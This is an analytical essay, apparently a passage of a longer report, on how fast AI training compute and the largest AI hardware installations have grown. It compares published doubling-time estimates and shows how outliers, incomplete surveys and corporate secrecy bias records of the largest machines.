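The record for mid-2024 is also uncertain, because estimates of the hardware behind GPT-4.5 vary. Epoch AI estimates that the model used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, starting around May 2024. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on the limits of AI scaling, uses a round figure of 100,000. If that is right, and all the chips were at Goodyear, Microsoft had a machine as large as the first version of Colossus about four months before Colossus itself. If the true number was nearer 40,000, Google's Papillion site was larger.

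Anyone copying recent entries into a historical record also has to check for details that owners or analysts updated after the date of the entry. For example, Epoch AI's list of record-setting sites gives Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, but Anthropic didn't agree to rent it until May 2026. The list apparently shows the latest user for every date.

### Published growth rates

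Forecasters often care more about the growth rate than about the names in the table. Published estimates range from almost no growth to more than tenfold growth a year, mostly because they measure different things over different periods.

| Source | What it tracks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's addendum | Well-known training runs | 1959–2012 | About 2 years | 1.4× |
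| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | Well-known runs that used a lot of compute | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems of regular scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Lyzhov | Largest known runs | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4× |
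| Epoch AI | Ten largest runs at each date | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |
| Pilz and colleagues | Ten fastest installations at each date | 2019–2025 | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Epoch AI | Largest data center | Since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3× |

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) compared the 300,000-fold increase since 2012 with the sevenfold increase that a two-year doubling would have produced. The increase was real, but it came from researchers catching up with hardware that already existed or that large companies could easily buy, not from machines becoming 300,000 times as powerful. Most of the early runs used one to eight GPUs, when the Titan supercomputer's peak performance was about 9,000 times that of AlexNet's hardware. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, and then new methods let researchers use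 many more at once. Epoch AI offers a similar explanation for the later slowdown, though without much confidence. It suggests that beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

Sevilla and colleagues reran OpenAI's analysis for almost the same period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, with 31 systems instead of 15. They got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small sample wasn't the main problem. When they extended the period to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

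Splitting that longer period at December 2017 makes growth appear faster in each half than over the whole. The doubling time is 3.7 months before the split and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months for the full period. The full-period rate is slower because it includes a drop between the two trend lines. The line for the earlier systems ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the later ones starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth as much. Anyone who quotes the rate for one half should also mention this drop.

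Sevilla and colleagues prefer to divide the systems into two groups. In their account, large companies began training models with unusually large amounts of computing power in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, while the computing power used to train ordinary milestone systems kept doubling every five or six months. The large models started at 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of the ordinary ones and then grew more slowly. The team first picked the large systems by eye and chose a statistical threshold afterward. A looser threshold raised the number of large systems from 20 to 32 but changed their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The 95% intervals for doubling time are 4.3 to 9.0 months for ordinary systems and 7.7 to 17.1 months for large ones. Because these overlap, the slower growth may still be noise.

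### AlphaGo Zero and the slowdown after 2018

In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The two systems came out 31 months apart, which implies a doubling time of about 4.4 years. With the estimates given earlier, 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 and 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero, the ratio is 2.1 and the doubling time is 2.4 years. Both ratios are within the usual error of such estimates, so a trend based on these two points can hardly distinguish slow growth from none.

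AlphaGo Zero strongly affects the measured trend because it used far more computing power than other systems of its time. Such an outlier makes growth look faster before its release and slower afterward, and it keeps some later systems from counting as record-setters. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues count seven record-setters with AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master included, and nine without them. In their table, excluding the two shortens the doubling time from 8.5 to 7.5 months. The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year with them included, which conflicts with the table's 8.5 months.

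Epoch AI tested the effect on a larger dataset, following the ten largest runs at each date instead of only the record-setter. After 2018, those runs grew by a factor of 3.3 a year with the two AlphaGo systems included and 4.2 without them. Epoch AI excludes the two systems because they played games and used most of their compute for simulation. That is fair for predicting the size of language models, but a hardware record should include them if their chips really worked together, since a machine's size doesn't depend on what its programs later led to.

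Lohn and Musser read the same period very differently from Lyzhov. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3. But by their own figures, the trend predicted 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared, 5.5 times what GPT-3 used. This put GPT-3 about eight months behind the trend, a gap that is easy to miss on a chart covering many factors of ten. They expected the trend to break within a few years, because by 2026 it would have required spending more than the US gross domestic product on one model.

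The trend did break. The trend line reached a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021 and would have passed 5.8 million around September 2022. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which equals about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, almost three years behind the trend.

Comparing predictions for GPT-4 shows how much the choice of trend matters. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The predictions below extrapolate from GPT-3 over the 34 months between the two releases.

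| Trend | Growth per year | Predicted FLOP for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to mid-2020 | 3.2× | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ten largest runs at each date, 2010 to mid-2020 | 6.9× | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling | 11.5× | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI's recommended range of four to five times a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵. This is less impressive than it looks because Epoch AI chose the range after seeing GPT-4.

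The measured growth rate for language models also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024. These models used far less at first than the largest systems in other fields, but had caught up by about 2020. After that, the computing power used to train the ten largest language models at each date grew about fivefold a year, close to the rate for the largest AI models of any kind.

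Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives a growth rate of five times a year since 2020, but secrecy now makes it harder to check. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest known run grew about 4.2 times a year. If Grok 4 was still the largest known run in November 2026, the rate to that date is only 3.1 times a year. Companies had stopped publishing their totals by then, so a record of known runs can flatten while actual runs keep growing.

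### Why training runs grow faster than machines

Training runs grow by a factor of four to five a year, while installations grow by a factor of 2.5. Most of this difference disappears when the two series cover the same kind of machine and account for longer runs.

| Series | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Leading installations of all owners, at 16 bits | 2.5× |
| Leading company-owned installations, at 16 bits | 2.7× |
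| Largest company-owned installations, at the fastest of 32, 16 or 8 bits | 3.0× |
| The same, multiplied by 1.4 for longer runs | 4.2× |
| Largest training runs, 2018–2024 | 4.2× |

Government and university machines lower the overall rate, because the leading ones grew by a factor of only 1.9 a year. Counting 8-bit speeds raises the company rate because newer chips gain more from low precision. The exact match at the bottom of the table is partly luck, because each rate has an error of at least several percent.

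In a related comparison, Pilz and colleagues estimated that the speed required for the largest runs grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, compared with 3.0 for the largest company machines. The difference wasn't statistically significant. They had to estimate the length of many runs from a trend, so the 3.4 figure depends partly on that trend.

Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Comparing annual growth factors of 1.4 for training time and 4.2 for total compute on a logarithmic scale gives a share closer to a quarter, but the two figures cover different periods. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and expects training times to reach that limit around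 2027. Total training compute could then grow only as fast as the computing power of the hardware, and someone who tracked only the totals might wrongly conclude that companies had stopped building larger installations.

The other sources of growth are more chips and faster chips. Among leading installations, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. In a separate breakdown of training compute, Epoch AI found that the number of chips accounted for 40% of the growth among the ten largest runs and 48% among the five largest. Starting the analysis in 2017, 2018 or 2019 made little difference.

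The recent doubling time of seven months for data centers isn't directly comparable with the slower nine months for installations. The data-center figure uses 8-bit speeds, covers a period of unusually high spending and follows only the largest site, whereas Pilz and colleagues followed the top ten. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a rate similar to the data-center one for the systems used to train leading models, with growth of about 3.55 times a year. It compares GPT-4's cluster with Stargate Abilene, for which its forecast was 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That forecast was roughly right, since Abilene's estimated 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 correspond to about 400,000 such chips.

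For comparison, the speed of the fastest machine on the Top500 list grew by a factor of only 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, according to a study that Pilz and colleagues cite. The rate from the early entries in the table of candidates is less stable because it depends on the starting machine. Achieved speed grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from GF11 in 1989 to Bunyip in 2000, but by 1.9 a year if the starting point is Warp in 1988.

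### Moravec's flat line and the doubling before 2010

Moravec thought the computing power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, a rate that gives an increase of about 120,000 times over Moravec's 30 years. Both can be right, because Moravec estimated the speed of the machine running a typical program, while Sevilla and colleagues estimated the total operations used to train selected systems.

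Longer training runs, without faster hardware, could account for the entire increase in training compute from 1960 to 1990. The trend line of Sevilla and colleagues starts at about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 and, at their rate of growth, reaches roughly 7 × 10⁵ FLOP in 1960 and 8 × 10¹⁰ in 1990. The VAX 780, a machine of about 1 MIPS, trained neural networks at around 10⁵ FLOP/s, so it would reach the 1960 total in seven seconds and the 1990 total in about ten days.

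They probably didn't, since some researchers had much faster machines. The Navlab network of 1988 took about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP, over 20 times the trend line for that year. It would have taken a VAX 780 three months, but Warp finished in 3.5 hours. The choice of systems also matters. Sevilla and colleagues looked for important results, which researchers with unusually fast computers may have been more likely to produce, while Moravec described the computers most people had.

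Moravec blamed shrinking budgets per machine for the flat line in AI computing power, but OpenAI found that periods of excitement and disappointment about AI had only a small effect on the compute used for training. OpenAI's finding isn't strong evidence against Moravec, because it had only ten rough estimates for the years before 2012.

Neither series gives the most powerful AI hardware of those decades, and old papers seldom include enough detail to work it out from the training totals.

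### How missing machines bias a maximum

An incomplete survey can estimate an average fairly well if the missing systems resemble the ones it found, but it can get the maximum wrong by missing just one system. If it has the sizes of the systems right, it can only underestimate the maximum.

Suppose a survey finds each system independently with probability p. The record names the true leader only if the survey found it, so the chance of being right is p, however many smaller systems the survey contains. For the largest known system to rank k-th in reality, the survey must have missed the k − 1 larger ones and found that one:

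chance of rank k = p × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

In a long list, the average rank works out to 1/p.

| Chance of finding each system | Average true rank of the largest one found | Chance of missing all of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 61% |
| 24% | 4.2 | 44% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1% |

The 15% row uses the middle of the coverage range that Pilz and colleagues estimated, although their range is for the share of total performance, not the share of systems. The 24% row is based on the 25 largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues knew the hardware used in six of them from sources other than reports of the run.

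A wrong rank matters more when the gaps between systems are large. Suppose Epoch AI's list were complete and a survey had a 50% chance of finding each of the five largest data centers of November 2026. The largest one it found would have, on average, about 80% of Colossus 2's computing power. With an 80% chance, the average would be 93%. The loss is modest because several sites are similar in size. It would be much larger in a year when one machine was far ahead, as AlphaGo Zero's total was in 2017.

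A missing system also shifts dates. If the true leader is r times as large as the largest known system, and the record grows by a factor of g each year, the record reaches any given size late by

delay in months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

The table compares growth of 2.5 times a year with the pre-2010 growth rate for training totals. The pre-2010 rate is a stand-in because nobody has a reliable rate for early AI machines.

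| Size of missing system compared with known leader | Delay at 2.5× a year | Delay at one doubling per 21.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 9 months | 21 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| 50 times | 4.3 years | 10 years |

The same error in computing power shifts the record by more years when growth is slow. GF11 was about 50 times as fast as Warp, so whether a single benchmark counts as AI use can move the late-1980s record by a decade. A 50-fold error would be very hard to make today, because a machine 50 times as large as Colossus 2 would need more AI chips than exist.

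If missing systems make every year's record too low by the same factor, the measured growth rate is still correct. The rate is distorted when coverage changes over time. Suppose the true record grows 2.5 times a year for six years. If the survey finds the leader at the start but only a machine half as large as the leader at the end, measured growth is 2.2 times a year. If it finds only a machine half as large as the leader at the start but finds the leader at the end, measured growth is 2.8 times a year. Joining an old, thin survey to a newer, better one therefore tends to overstate growth. Pilz and colleagues started their trend in 2019 partly because their earlier data were too limited.

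### When some machines are easier to find

Some machines are easier to find than others, and a record depends only on finding the few largest. If the owner of the largest machine announces it at a press event, the record may be right even if the survey misses 85% of the other machines. Large sites are also easier to see from above and attract more local news.

Secrecy, by contrast, biases the record toward open companies. Suppose two companies each own the largest machine half the time, and a survey has a 95% chance of finding the open company's machine but only a 20% chance of finding the secretive company's. The record is right about 58% of the time, but it credits the open company with the largest machine 86% of the time and the secretive one only 10%. In the remaining 4%, the survey finds neither machine. Someone reading the record would think that the open company had dominated the field.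 Google is the obvious real concern because its fleet is large and little publicized.

The assumption that the survey finds each machine independently also fails when an owner is secretive. If Google had the three largest clusters in some year, a survey that missed one would probably miss all three. If the survey had an independent 50% chance of finding each machine, it would miss all three about 13% of the time. If it had a 50% chance of finding all of an owner's machines and otherwise found none, it would miss all three half the time.

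Errors in the size estimates raise the estimated maximum. When several sites are about equally large, the one with the highest estimate is often the one the analyst has overestimated most. If five sites had the same power, and the errors were independent and typical of Epoch AI's power estimates, the highest estimate would typically be about a third too high. Premature announcements, such as Musk's for Colossus 2, have a similar effect.

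The upward and downward errors don't reliably cancel. For the early decades, missing machines are probably the larger problem, because the few surviving benchmarks are fairly accurate and the list of machines is very short. For late 2026, several sites are close enough in size that errors in the estimates could change their ranking even if no site were missing.
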